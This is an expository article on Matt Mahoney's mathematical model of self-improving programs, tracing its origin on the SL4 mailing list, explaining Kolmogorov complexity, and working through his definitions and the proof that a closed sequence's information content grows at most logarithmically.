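# Mahoney's model of self-improving programs and its logarithmic limit

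## The question the model was built to answer

In recursive self-improvement, a program produces a better program, which produces a better one in turn, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, before it had that name. He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the passage at the start of his survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. By 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about "seed AI", a system that people would design to understand and modify itself, and Steve Omohundro was arguing that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*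 (2026) collects both statements along with later ones.

None of this was a mathematical model. In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, asked whether anyone had one, and three months later he drafted one himself. In his model, a seed program outputs a successor, which outputs its own successor, and so on without end. The generation number n gives a program's place in the sequence, so it counts rewrites rather than elapsed time. The process is closed, meaning it is deterministic and receives no data, random bits or outside judgement after the start. Mahoney proved a limit on how much information the programs in such a sequence can come to contain.

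Mahoney's closed setting is much stricter than current usage of "recursive self-improvement". *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that definitions of the term now vary widely. All of them involve some feedback from what AI models can do to how fast AI models improve, but some writers count any such feedback and others count only feedback above a certain strength. An AI company whose models help write the next model's training code would meet the looser definition but not Mahoney's, because the company keeps adding data, hardware and human judgement.

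### The challenge to the mailing list

On 15 June 2008, Mahoney (2008) posted *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list for discussing the technological singularity. He asked for a simulated environment in which agents raise their own intelligence, or a reasonable stand-in for it, without outside help.

Mahoney ruled out genetic algorithms and teaching as answers. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to copies of a program and keeps the copies that score well. This does produce better programs, but the programmer, not the agents, chose the fitness function that determines the score, so part of the intelligence came from outside. He excluded teaching for a similar reason, since a student who is told how to improve has not worked out the improvement. Genetic algorithms already existed, so allowing them would have made the question trivial.

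Mahoney then listed four arguments for self-improvement. People improve themselves by going to school, practising and reading, though he added that this arguably doesn't count. Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would give computers the capacity of a human brain within a few decades. Making a machine more intelligent should be a simple hardware upgrade. And evolution used only about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to build a brain that can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge, so a brain has room for about a hundred copies of its own source code.

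The last of these is clever, but having room to store a code is not the same as understanding it. Yampolskiy later replied that people can read their own DNA but still cannot explain how it produces their intelligence. The formal model leaves out the two hardware arguments, since every program in the sequence runs on the same idealised computer.

Against self-improvement he also had four points:

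- A Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.
- As far as he knew, nobody had a model of the process, in people, animals, machines or software, that did without evolution.

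Yampolskiy's 2015 conference paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, turned the second point into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then the rewriting was a step in the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. This proves less than it appears to, because it credits the original program with everything its descendants will ever do. By that measure no program can improve, however much more its descendants achieve.

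Mahoney drew a practical conclusion from the fourth point. If self-improvement is possible at all, it should be possible in miniature, with agents far less intelligent than people improving up to the computational limits of their small world. If nobody can build even that, he asked, why believe that humans are about to do it for real? But John von Neumann had suggested decades earlier, in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that machines below a critical size build only simpler machines, while above that size the process can become explosive. If von Neumann was right, toy agents would fail because they are too small, and we could infer little about larger systems from their failure.

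### From the question to a manuscript

Stuart Armstrong, another member of the list, offered what he called a crude model, in which the agents started with an artificial handicap. Mahoney (2008) did not accept it. In his reply of 20 June, *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, he objected that removing a handicap can only return an agent to the level it had before the designer crippled it, and that the agents would have to be able to tell whether their offspring were free of the handicap. He also said that "figuring it out for themselves" meant that the parent alone decides which of its children are fit. He considered several tests a parent might use, including chess matches between parent and child, and found flaws in his own proposals. Still, he wrote, there "ought to be at least a mathematical model".

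On 14 September Mahoney announced that he had written what he called a "(rather trivial)" self-improving program and drafted a paper that tried to define recursive self-improvement rigorously. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), a later message by a list member who signed as Denis, preserves the announcement and the exchange that followed.

Denis had focused on the idea of a program that rewrites itself. A computer's memory holds program and data in the same kind of cells, and a running program can write to any of them. If it overwrites some of its own instructions, it gains only the use of those few extra cells. Seen from one level down, a program that appears to change itself is a fixed program changing its data.

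Mahoney agreed in his answer of 16 September. He wrote that under the draft's definitions, a self-improving program was no different from a simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would score higher if it had more time to run. He asked how self-improvement could be defined in a meaningful way, and gave examples instead of a definition. Those he might accept included knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge, books on how to write books, software that helps engineers write software, computers that help design faster computers, and the genetic engineering of larger human brains. He would not accept machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic development.

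He again distinguishes the lists by outside information. In true self-improvement, the agents making the improvement know the goal and how to compute it, and can test whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. In the rejected cases, the agents and the larger system have different goals. A teacher's goals differ from a student's, and evolution favours competitive fitness while the animals it shapes seek food and sex.

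The distinction is less clear than Mahoney hoped. Someone who writes a book on how to write books has read other people's books and watched readers respond to them, and that experience looks a lot like information that was not available at the start. Mahoney seems to have noticed the difficulty, because he ended the message by asking how to express the idea formally as a property of Turing machines.

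Both of Yampolskiy's 2015 papers cite the manuscript as *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs* and date it 2010, which suggests that Mahoney kept revising it after the 2008 draft. Mahoney published it himself. Yampolskiy and Reddy (2020), whose preprint *Artificial Superintelligence* reuses its definitions, both list Mahoney's website as the only source, and neither names a journal or conference. Yampolskiy's one-paragraph summary, nearly identical in his two papers, is the fullest account of the model by anyone other than Mahoney, and most later readers probably learned of the result there. The lack of a publisher matters less than it would for an experiment, because the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

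### Measuring the information in a program

Of the four objections on Mahoney's list, the one about algorithmic complexity was the most likely to become a theorem and the closest to his own work. He received his doctorate from Florida Tech in 2003 and, according to *Matt Mahoney's Home Page*, worked until 2015 as a chief scientist specialising in data compression. A similar impossibility result in compression shows that nobody can keep shrinking a file by feeding a compressor its own output.

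The objection depends on a measure of how much information a program contains. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently had the idea of using the length of the program's shortest description. Counting lines of source code wouldn't work, because anyone can pad a program with useless lines.

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. The information content of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine output x. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity or algorithmic complexity. A program is a string of bits, so K applies to programs too, and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs P.

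A short loop can print a string of a million zeros, given the number 1,000,000 to count up to. That number takes 20 binary digits to write, so K is the length of the loop plus about 20 bits, a tiny fraction of the string's length. A billion zeros would need only ten more bits.

Now take the record of a million coin flips. A program can always contain the whole record and print it, so K cannot exceed a million by more than a small constant. There is almost certainly no shorter program, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but at most 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits. The same count shows that fewer than one in a million such records have a program that saves more than 20 bits. Mahoney (2010) gives the equivalent figure for ordinary files in *Data Compression Explained*, where he states that less than 0.4% of all strings will shrink by even one byte.

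A string can seem patternless and still contain almost no information, as measured by K. Mahoney's example is the first million digits of π. A compressor that treats the digits as independent and equally likely needs about 415,000 bytes to store them, but programs as small as 52 bytes can compute π. K measures the information needed to specify a string and does not count the time a machine takes to produce it.

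All of this depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. If a string has a short program on machine A, we can make one for machine B by attaching that program to an interpreter, a program for B that imitates A. The new program is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. The lecture notes *Kolmogorov Complexity* (2002) prove this as the invariance theorem. The constant can be much larger than a single short program, but it doesn't affect the rate of growth over an endless sequence of programs, and Mahoney's result concerns that rate.

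No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, shortest first, and prints the first one whose K is at least a billion bits. This second program consists of the K-calculator, a loop, and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits. Unless the calculator is enormous (in which case we choose a bigger number), the second program is far shorter than a billion bits. It would print a string that, by assumption, no program so short can print, so the K-calculator cannot exist.

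One can still prove that K is *at most* some value by finding a program of that length that prints the string. Mahoney's theorem is an upper bound of this kind, so it can hold even though nobody could calculate the exact information content of each program in the sequence.

The last piece of notation, O(log n), describes a quantity that, from some point on, stays below a fixed multiple of the logarithm of n. In base 2 the logarithm is roughly the number of binary digits in n, so it is about 10 for a thousand, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Each doubling of n adds one. The notation does not specify the size of the multiple or of any fixed starting amount, such as the information already in the seed program, which might be very large.

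Mahoney's original objection was wrong as he first put it, because a machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. Peter de Blanc showed this in a message to the list on 22 June 2008. McCabe (2008) quotes the message in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* and accepts it as correct. Suppose a machine builds a copy of itself, identical except for a model number stored in memory, which goes up by one each time. It has infinitely many descendants, all different. But only finitely many machines can have a complexity no greater than the first machine's, because there are only finitely many programs of that length or less. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first machine, and the parent of the first such descendant has output a machine more complex than itself.

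The growth is very slow because only the model number changes, and writing the number n takes about log n bits. These machines do not improve themselves, since a higher model number does not make a copy better at anything. Mahoney's main result is that programs that do improve themselves, in a closed process, gain information no faster than this, so the information content of the nth program, K(Pₙ), is O(log n). Yampolskiy took this to imply that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. That is an interpretation, since the theorem bounds only the length of a program's shortest description.

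## What counts as a goal, an improvement and a self-improving program

Mahoney's bound applies to every program that meets his definition of self-improvement. To reach that definition, he first defines what it means for a program to have a goal and for one program to improve on another. The resulting definition includes some programs that nobody would call intelligent and leaves out some clear cases of improvement.

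### Having a goal

As Yampolskiy reports the definition, a goal is a function G: N → R that takes a program's output, represented as a natural number, and returns a real number as its score. Natural numbers can represent outputs because any output, whether a chess move or a book, is a string of symbols, and we can number all possible strings.

The definition puts no restriction on G, so the goal can be useless or even uncomputable. A few days before he announced his draft, Mahoney had objected to a similar looseness in a proposal by Rene de Visser, who had suggested on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that a system be measured by its output relative to the resources it uses. Mahoney replied that this measure would count a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" forever as intelligent, and that people cannot define which output is useful above their own level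 of intelligence. The draft does not solve this problem, because its definition allows any G, including one that rewards long printouts of "paperclip".

Programs run on a fixed universal machine L. For a program P and a number t, P(t) is the number that P outputs when it runs on L with input t for at most t steps. If P has not halted after t steps, P(t) is 0. A program that halts in time always outputs a positive number, so a 0 can only mean that the program ran out of time.

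The number t is therefore both the time limit and the input, so the program can read its own time limit. Each run starts afresh. P(1,000) is the program's output when it is given 1,000 steps, and it need not resemble P(999).

P has goal G at time t if both of these hold:

- ∃t′ > t: G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)). Some longer run scores higher.
- ∀t′ > t: G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)). No longer run scores lower.

Yampolskiy adds that if P has goal G, without specifying a time, then G(P(t)) never falls and has no maximum for t greater than some constant C. The constant allows for a start-up period in which the program is too slow to produce anything.

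Having no maximum is a weaker condition than growing without limit. The scores 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep rising but never reach 1. A program with these scores has the goal, as does a program with scores 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A goal in this sense is a pattern in a program's scores, and the program need not represent the goal or pursue it. For example, if G rewards large numbers, the scores of a program that copies its input t to its output rise with t, so the program has the goal of printing large numbers. It also has the goal of printing numbers with many digits, and many other goals.

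### Improving on another program

Q improves on P with respect to G when three conditions hold. First, both programs must have goal G (the summary has "goal Q" here, which looks like a misprint). Second, Q must score higher than P at some t, ∃t: G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)). The third condition was probably meant to rule out a Q that scores higher at one running time and lower at others, but the published wording cannot be right. Yampolskiy's longer paper gives it as ¬∃t, t′ > t: G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)), which means that Q doesn't score higher than P at any t that has a later t′. Since there is always a later t′, this contradicts the second condition, and no program could ever improve on another. Yampolskiy's conference paper has the same inequality in both conditions.

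There are at least three ways to repair the line by changing a few symbols:

- **Everywhere:** ¬∃t: G(P(t)) > G(Q(t)). P never scores higher than Q, at any running time.
- **Eventual:** ¬∃t′ > t: G(P(t′)) > G(Q(t′)), where t is a running time at which Q scores higher. After that point P never scores higher again.
- **Loose:** ¬∃t ∀t′ > t: G(P(t′)) > G(Q(t′)). There is no point after which P always scores higher.

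The eventual reading seems most likely. It gives t′ a purpose, which the everywhere reading does not, and it avoids the loose reading's problem with cycles. But the line is garbled, so this is still a guess, and the results for some of the cases below depend on the reading.

### Producing a successor

An improving sequence with respect to G is an infinite list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which Pᵢ₊₁ improves on Pᵢ for every i > 0. The programs can come from any source, so a team of human programmers could write each one by hand.

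Mahoney allowed −1 as an extra input to connect the programs in a sequence. A program attempts the goal when given an ordinary t, and outputs a number that encodes another program when given −1. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program with respect to G if and only if Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i > 0 and the resulting sequence is an improving sequence. This means that each program outputs the next, better one.

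A run cannot have a time limit of −1 steps, so presumably a program may take any amount of time to write its successor, provided that it halts. In that case, even a program that needs a billion years to write its successor can satisfy the definition.

Programs in this scheme don't overwrite anything, so P₁ still exists after it outputs P₂. Yampolskiy reaches the same point by asking what "self" refers to if most of a system's source code changes from one generation to the next. He suggests reading the first two words of the term as "recursive source-code", meaning that a system tries to create a different system that better achieves the same goals. Mahoney's definition fits that description well.

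In another respect, Mahoney's definition requires much less than Yampolskiy's. Yampolskiy defines recursive self-improvement as a system getting better at getting better, with improvements that become more substantial over time. In Mahoney's definition, G scores only the outputs for ordinary values of t, so a successor has to score higher than its parent but need not be any better at writing successors.

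### A program that meets the definition

Neither Yampolskiy nor Reddy reprints Mahoney's own "rather trivial" program, so the one below is a reconstruction from the definitions. It is probably similar to the original, because Reddy's preprint appears to borrow wording from Mahoney's manuscript and takes G to be "the identity goal". Under that goal, a program's score is the number it prints, G(n) = n, and larger is better.

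Program i prints t + i when given t. When given −1, it prints its own source code with i increased by one. This is Peter de Blanc's self-copying machine, except that each copy also adds its model number to its output, and the goal rewards this.

A program can print its own source code by storing most of its text as a template with a gap, then printing the template with a quoted copy of the template in the gap. Here the template has a second gap for the number i. Every program in the sequence therefore has the same text apart from that number, and Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i.

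Checking the other clauses takes more care, because a program needs time to do the addition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the machine takes 100 steps to start and finish, plus 10 steps for each binary digit of t or i, whichever is longer. Program 1 then needs 180 steps when t is 180, which has eight binary digits, and 180 is the first value of t at which it finishes in time. The scores of three programs look like this:

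| Time limit t | Program 1 | Program 255 | Program 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 181 | 435 | 0 |
| 190 | 191 | 445 | 446 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,255 | 1,256 |

Each program has the goal. Past its start-up period, program i scores t + i, which goes up by one whenever t does, so some longer run always scores higher and none scores lower. Every program eventually gets past start-up, because the number of steps it needs grows with the number of digits in t, which grows much more slowly than t. On a real machine, an addition with many carries might miss the deadline at t = 181 after an easier one had met it at t = 180, and the score would drop back to 0. The constant C is needed to prevent this, because a longer run must never score lower.

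Once both programs have started up, program i + 1 is ahead of program i by exactly one at every t, but it can take longer to start. Program 256 needs ten more steps to start than program 255, because 256 has nine binary digits and 255 has eight. From t = 180 to t = 189, program 255 therefore prints a number and program 256 prints nothing in time. Under the everywhere reading, program 256 does not improve on program 255, so the sequence fails at that point. Under the eventual reading the sequence succeeds, because program 256 leads from t = 190 onward.

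The same thing happens if we fix t and go down the sequence. With a limit of 1,000 steps, these made-up timings leave time for 90 binary digits. The scores rise by one per generation until i reaches 2⁹⁰, about 10²⁷, and from then on every program scores 0. The exact cutoff depends on the invented timings, but there is one on any machine that handles a limited number of digits per step. Any fixed time limit therefore allows only finitely many improvements, and they continue without end only if the limit keeps increasing.

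The example also shows that only the order of the scores matters. If the goal for the same programs is changed to G(n) = 2ⁿ, each successor scores twice as much as its parent. If it is changed to G(n) = n/(n + 1), the scores approach 1 in ever smaller steps. Under all three goals, the same programs beat the same programs at the same running times. The definitions use only comparisons of higher and lower, so any rescaling of G that preserves the order of the scores gives the same results. Mahoney's definition therefore cannot distinguish among Yudkowsky's three trajectories for self-improvement, reported by Yampolskiy, which Yudkowsky named "fizzle", "combust" and "explode" in order of steepness.

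### Goals that a program can complete

Some goals have a highest possible score. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, in which no further improvement is possible because researchers worked out perfect play in 2007. Suppose someone did the same for chess, and let G be the fraction of positions in which a program's table of moves gives the best move. A program that fills in the whole table correctly within a million steps scores 1 for every t from a million on. Running it longer cannot raise the score, so by Mahoney's definition the program does not have the goal of playing chess well.

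No program has that goal. Chess has finitely many positions, so there are finitely many possible scores, and a score that never falls must eventually stop rising. An improving sequence needs programs that have the goal, so no such sequence exists for chess scored this way.

This excludes some obvious improvements. If one program completes the table in a million steps and its successor does it in a thousand, both reach the top score and stay there, so neither has the goal and the two can't be compared. Most people would still call the successor better, and Yampolskiy lists "solving same problems faster" as the first kind of improvement a program can make.

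Choosing a goal that nobody can finish avoids this problem. Reddy mentions a program that looks for large prime numbers within t steps. There is no largest prime, so a higher score always exists. For chess, the goal could be to play well on larger and larger boards. However, whoever applies the definition decides whether to choose an open-ended goal, and many practical tasks are not open-ended.

The definition also requires the sequence of improvements to be infinite. Yampolskiy describes running a program that speeds up other programs on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. This program makes several useful improvements to itself but fails the definition because the improvements end. A program that made a million major improvements and then stopped would also fail, while the program that prints t + i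 passes.

### Tiny gains and programs that take turns winning

The definition requires a higher score at only one value of t. Suppose program i prints 2t + 1 when t is at most i and 2t when t is larger, and the sequence starts at i = 1,000 so that start-up times don't matter. After start-up, programs 1,000 and 1,001 give the same output at every running time except t = 1,001, where the newer program prints 2,003 instead of 2,002. Under the eventual reading, this step and every later one count as improvements.

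Although the sequence improves without end, someone who always runs these programs for a million steps sees only one improvement. The output stays at 2,000,000 for 999,000 generations, then rises by one and never changes again.

Two programs with the same goal can also alternately outperform each other. Suppose P and Q both have the goal of printing large numbers. At running time t, P prints the largest even number no greater than t, and Q prints the largest odd number no greater than t. After start-up, P's number is larger by one when t is even, and Q's is larger by one when t is odd.

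If the definition required only a higher score at some t, P and Q would each improve on the other. The sequence P, Q, P, Q, … would then be improving, and it would be self-improving if each program printed the other on input −1. This "improvement" could continue forever without either program changing or any growth in information content.

Whether the cycle can occur therefore depends on the missing condition. The loose reading allows it, since neither program stays ahead permanently. The everywhere reading rules it out because each program is sometimes behind. The eventual reading also rules it out, because whenever Q gets ahead, P scores higher again at the next step.

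Under the eventual reading, longer cycles are also impossible. Suppose Q improves on P and R improves on Q. From some point on, R never scores below Q and Q never scores below P, so R never scores below P. At the later of the two running times at which Q takes the lead over P and R takes the lead over Q, at least one of those leads is strict, so R scores higher than P. Hence R improves on P. If a sequence of improvements returned to its starting program, that program would improve on itself, which is impossible because it would need a higher score than its own.

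These readings avoid cycles but make many pairs of programs incomparable. For example, neither the even program nor the odd program improves on the other. Yampolskiy describes a similar obstacle, the "multidimensionality of optimization", in which one program is better at chess and another at poker, so it is unclear which is the improvement. Mahoney's model avoids that problem because G gives each output a single number, which fixes how much chess is worth relative to poker. But one program can still be better on short runs and another on long runs, and the model has no rule for weighing the gain against the loss.

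### Code, data and the word "self"

According to Denis (2008, *A model of RSI*), a program that seems to rewrite itself is a fixed program changing its data, and the few memory cells it gains by overwriting its own instructions matter less as the computation grows.

Denis illustrated the point with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The usual program keeps a list of tasks. For three discs, the list starts with one entry, "move three discs from A to C". The program replaces this with three entries: move two discs from A to B, move one disc from A to C, and move two discs from B to C. It then breaks up the two-disc entries in the same way, and carries out and deletes each single-disc move as it comes to the top. After seven moves the list is empty.

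Someone who looked only at the list would see a set of instructions that keeps rewriting itself, but would be "watching the wrong program", as Denis put it. The few lines of code that expand the entries never change.

The same reply applies to the program that prints t + i. Its successors differ only in the value of i, which a programmer would normally call a variable, so a single program with a counter could replace the whole sequence.

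Mahoney conceded that his definitions do not separate a self-improving program from an ordinary program with a goal, but he did not explain why. For any goal that a program can compute, we can construct the ordinary program. It stores P₁ as data, runs P₁ on input −1 to get P₂, then runs P₂ on −1 to get P₃, and so on. Between these steps, it runs all the programs it has obtained, with increasingly long time limits, and saves the highest-scoring output so far. When its own time is nearly up, it prints that output.

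With more time, this program follows the same schedule for longer, so its score never falls. Its score also has no maximum, because every program in the sequence can beat any score it has reached if it runs for longer. The program therefore has goal G. Given enough time, it matches any score that any program in the sequence achieves, although it takes more steps. It never outputs a successor or changes its own instructions.

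A much simpler program, one that prints 2t, eventually overtakes every program in the reconstructed example's sequence and stays ahead, because 2t is greater than t + i as soon as t is greater than i. Under the eventual reading, it therefore improves on all of them, even though it is a single line of code with no successors. The definition gives no basis for considering the infinite series of self-improvements more impressive.

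Denis's argument shows that self-rewriting adds no special power, since a fixed program can always do the rewriting on its data. It doesn't rule out real gains. When someone replaces a slow sorting program with a fast one, the sorting gets faster even though the software that runs programs on the computer stays the same. Denis accepted that a program that searches for better behaviour without using other people's data could be a good idea. He objected to describing it as a program that rewrites itself.

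### Mahoney's attempt at a repair

Mahoney tried to recover the distinction by listing what should and should not count as self-improvement, but his definitions exclude some of the cases he accepts and include some that he rejects.

Mahoney lists computers that help design faster computers among the things he might accept as self-improvement. In his model, however, every program runs on the same machine L, and t counts steps rather than seconds. A faster computer takes just as many steps, so it is not an improvement in the model. Larger human brains don't qualify either, because the standard idealised computer already has unlimited memory.

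Mahoney lists machine learning among the things he would reject. Yet a program could generate its own practice problems, learn from them and output a successor with the lessons built in. If the scores kept rising, it would satisfy every clause of his definitions. An evolutionary program could also satisfy them if it used a fixed rule instead of true random numbers. Mahoney rejected evolution because the agents and the larger system have different goals, but his definitions mention only one goal and do not specify whose it is.

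Mahoney had stated the requirement slightly differently a few days earlier, when he asked for a model in which the parent, not the environment, decides the goal and measures progress towards it. In the formal version, whoever applies the definition chooses the goal G, so neither the parent nor the environment decides it.

Mahoney's informal criterion is that agents know their goal and can test their offspring against it. We might add this to the model by requiring each program to contain a subroutine for G and to output a successor only after checking that the successor is an improvement.

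A parent program cannot confirm by testing alone that its proposed successor is an improvement under the eventual reading. It can run the successor at a thousand values of t and compare the scores, but under that reading the successor must never fall behind again at any later t, and no finite number of trials can establish that. The parent would need a proof, and no general method works for every program. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no program can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour.

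The requirement defeats its own purpose, because a proof can still be easy for simple programs. The program that prints t + i could meet it by including the identity function as its subroutine for G, along with a short proof that t + i + 1 is greater than t + i and that the extra start-up time is finite. The requirement would therefore keep this trivial program and exclude many interesting ones whose improvements are hard to prove. The definitions that Yampolskiy later summarised, from a version of the manuscript that he dates to 2010, include no such requirement.

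On 12 October Denis replied with his own proposal, which started from problems rather than programs. He treated a problem as a partial definition of a program and sorted problems by difficulty. In the easiest cases a simple algorithm defines the problem, and solving it means implementing the algorithm. More often the problem has a complete specification, such as a list of constraints, and a short program could find the answer by brute force but would need an impossible amount of time or memory. He thought programmers spend most of their effort making such programs efficient enough to run. In the hardest cases the definition is incomplete, as in predicting how a sequence of numbers continues.

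Mahoney's general method for solving a problem had three steps: find the shortest program that defines the problem, find an equivalent program that can run with the resources available, and run that one. Self-improvement would mean finding ways to carry out these steps with less time and memory. The method could be applied to itself, but he considered that far beyond what computers can do. The first step is impossible in general, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string.

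Denis's solution was to give up complete generality. The problems people face are a small part of all mathematically possible problems, so a system could use knowledge about which kinds occur. In a closed process, that knowledge would have to be in the seed program already or be computable from it. But unlike Mahoney's definitions, Denis's proposal counts a program as an improvement if it gives the same perfect answers in a thousandth of the time.

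## Why information content grows at most as the logarithm of the generation number

In a closed process, anyone who has the seed program can recreate every later program by running the sequence again. The seed and the number n are therefore enough to specify the nth program. Writing n takes only about log n bits, which gives Mahoney's bound. Yampolskiy reports the result without its proof, so the proof below is the standard argument for such processes. Mahoney's own version may differ in detail.

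### The proof

Consider a short routine that starts with P₁ and n:

1. Load P₁.
2. Run the loaded program on input −1 until it halts, then load the program it outputs in its place.
3. Carry out step 2 a total of n − 1 times.
4. Print the loaded program.

If n is 4, the routine runs P₁ to get P₂, runs P₂ to get P₃, runs P₃ to get P₄, and prints P₄. Each run halts because Mahoney's definition requires Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i.

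We can turn this into a single program that needs no input. It consists of the routine, then the shortest program that outputs P₁, then the shortest program that outputs n. The whole thing prints Pₙ, so K(Pₙ) cannot be greater than its length:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

Here c is the length of the routine. It doesn't depend on n, because the text of a loop is the same however many times the loop runs. The programs run on a machine L. If we measure K on a different machine, c also includes the length of an interpreter for L.

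The seed is the same throughout the sequence, so K(P₁) is a constant too. Only K(n) can grow, and it is at most about log n + 2 log log n, with logarithms in base 2. This gives the O(log n) bound.

The loop in the proof matters because applying a single-step argument repeatedly would allow much more growth. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the single-step argument: a program cannot output one that is more complex than itself by more than a constant, because a short routine can simulate the first program and then run its output. If each generation may add that constant again, then with a constant of 100 bits, a million generations could add 100 million bits. The loop replaces the million separate constants with one routine and a counter that needs fewer than 30 bits. The information content may therefore rise by 100 bits at some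 steps, but it cannot keep doing so.

The same inequality holds for any system that computes its states from a fixed rule and a fixed starting state. The information in the state at time t is at most the information in the rule, the starting state and the number t, plus a constant. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) derive this in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, a study of evolution in which new and sometimes more complex organisms keep appearing. In Mahoney's model, the states are the programs, and the rule is to run the current program on −1.

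### Marking where n ends

The proof joins several pieces of code end to end, so the machine needs a way to detect where each piece stops. A program consists only of 0s and 1s, so a comma can't separate the pieces, and marking the boundaries takes extra bits (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

One way to mark where n ends is to write a zero for each of its binary digits, then a 1, then the digits themselves. The machine counts the zeros to determine how many digits to read after the 1. This takes about 2 log n bits, twice as many as the digits alone. For large n, a shorter encoding writes the length of n in binary before n itself and uses the zeros only to show how many digits that length has.

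Take n = 1,000, which is 1111101000 in binary. Every binary number starts with a 1, so we can leave that out and write the other nine digits, 111101000. We then have to tell the machine to read nine digits. Nine is 1001, or 001 without its leading 1. That is three digits, so the code begins with three zeros and a 1:

0001 001 111101000

The spaces are only for readability. The machine counts three zeros, reads three digits after the 1, and restores the missing 1 to get 1001, which is binary for nine, so it reads nine more digits. The code takes 16 bits, while the number alone takes ten. In general, the code for n takes log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, with each logarithm rounded down.

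Some bits beyond log n are unavoidable. Suppose we fill an endless tape with coin flips. The chance that the tape begins with a particular code of length l is 2⁻ˡ. If no code is the beginning of another, the tape can begin with at most one of them, so these chances add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. If every n had a code of only log n bits, its chance would be 1/n, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Allowing a fixed number of extra bits wouldn't help, since that only divides the total by a constant. With log n + 2 log log n bits, the chances shrink fast enough that their total is finite.

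Repeating the trick on the length of the length, and so on, reduces the overhead a little further. Bédard shows that K(n) exceeds log n + log log n + log log log n for infinitely many n, so little more reduction is possible. Right after Mahoney's result, Yampolskiy mentions a similar-looking series from Yudkowsky, log(n) + log(log(n)) and so on, but that series is a hypothetical rate of return on reinvested intelligence and is unrelated to encoding n.

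The overhead also depends on how the machine detects the end of its program. On some idealised machines, a blank follows the program and marks its end. We can then put n last and leave its end unmarked. The seed's description still needs an end marker, but this adds only a fixed number of bits. The bound becomes log n plus a constant that depends on the seed, which is still O(log n).

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses the cruder figure of 2 log n in the opposite direction. It describes a system that keeps extending its own concepts. A fixed program simulating the system would need at most 2 log n of information, plus a constant, to specify step n, so a history that contains more than that cannot come from a fixed program. One theorem in the paper depends on the system's accumulated history eventually exceeding this level. To ensure that it does, the paper assumes that the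 system keeps receiving material that no fixed program can compute from the history. This assumption fails in Mahoney's closed process, because one fixed routine computes every successor.

### How slowly the bound rises

Suppose the seed program has an information content of one megabyte, or 8,000,000 bits. The table gives the upper bound at three points in the sequence, leaving out the constant c.

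| Generation n | Binary digits in n | Bits to write n with its end marked | Upper bound on K(Pₙ), without c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 16 | 8,000,016 |
| 1 million | 20 | 28 | 8,000,028 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 38 | 8,000,038 |

Doubling the generation number n adds one binary digit to n, so it adds one bit to the bound (and, rarely, two more for the end marker). Going from the millionth program to the two-millionth allows as much new information as going from the first to the second.

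Raising the bound by a kilobyte would require an n with about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits. No physical process could reach that many generations. A machine that had made a billion billion rewrites every second since the Big Bang would now be at a generation number with 119 binary digits. Its latest program could contain at most about 130 bits more than the seed, plus c, and the routine might well take more than 130 bits.

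With a seed this large, the notation O(log n) is a little misleading. It describes what happens as n goes to infinity, and log n doesn't reach the size of the seed until n has about eight million binary digits. In any sequence that someone could run, the information content never rises noticeably above its starting value. A larger seed would raise that starting value without changing how fast the information content can grow.

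### A program can output a more complex one

The bound is easy to confuse with a claim on Mahoney's original list of objections, that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Yampolskiy reports both in the same paper, citing the mailing-list post for that claim and the manuscript for the logarithmic bound. If that claim were true, K(Pₙ) would never exceed K(P₁), whereas the bound allows K(Pₙ) to grow logarithmically with n.

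Peter de Blanc's self-copying machine is the counterexample, and his counting argument also limits how many generations can pass before information content grows. If the first machine has an information content of 500 bits, at least one of the first 2⁵⁰¹ machines must have more, because only 2⁵⁰¹ − 1 programs are 500 bits or shorter.

The same argument works for any number of bits, not just 500, so the information content of the copies eventually exceeds any given level.

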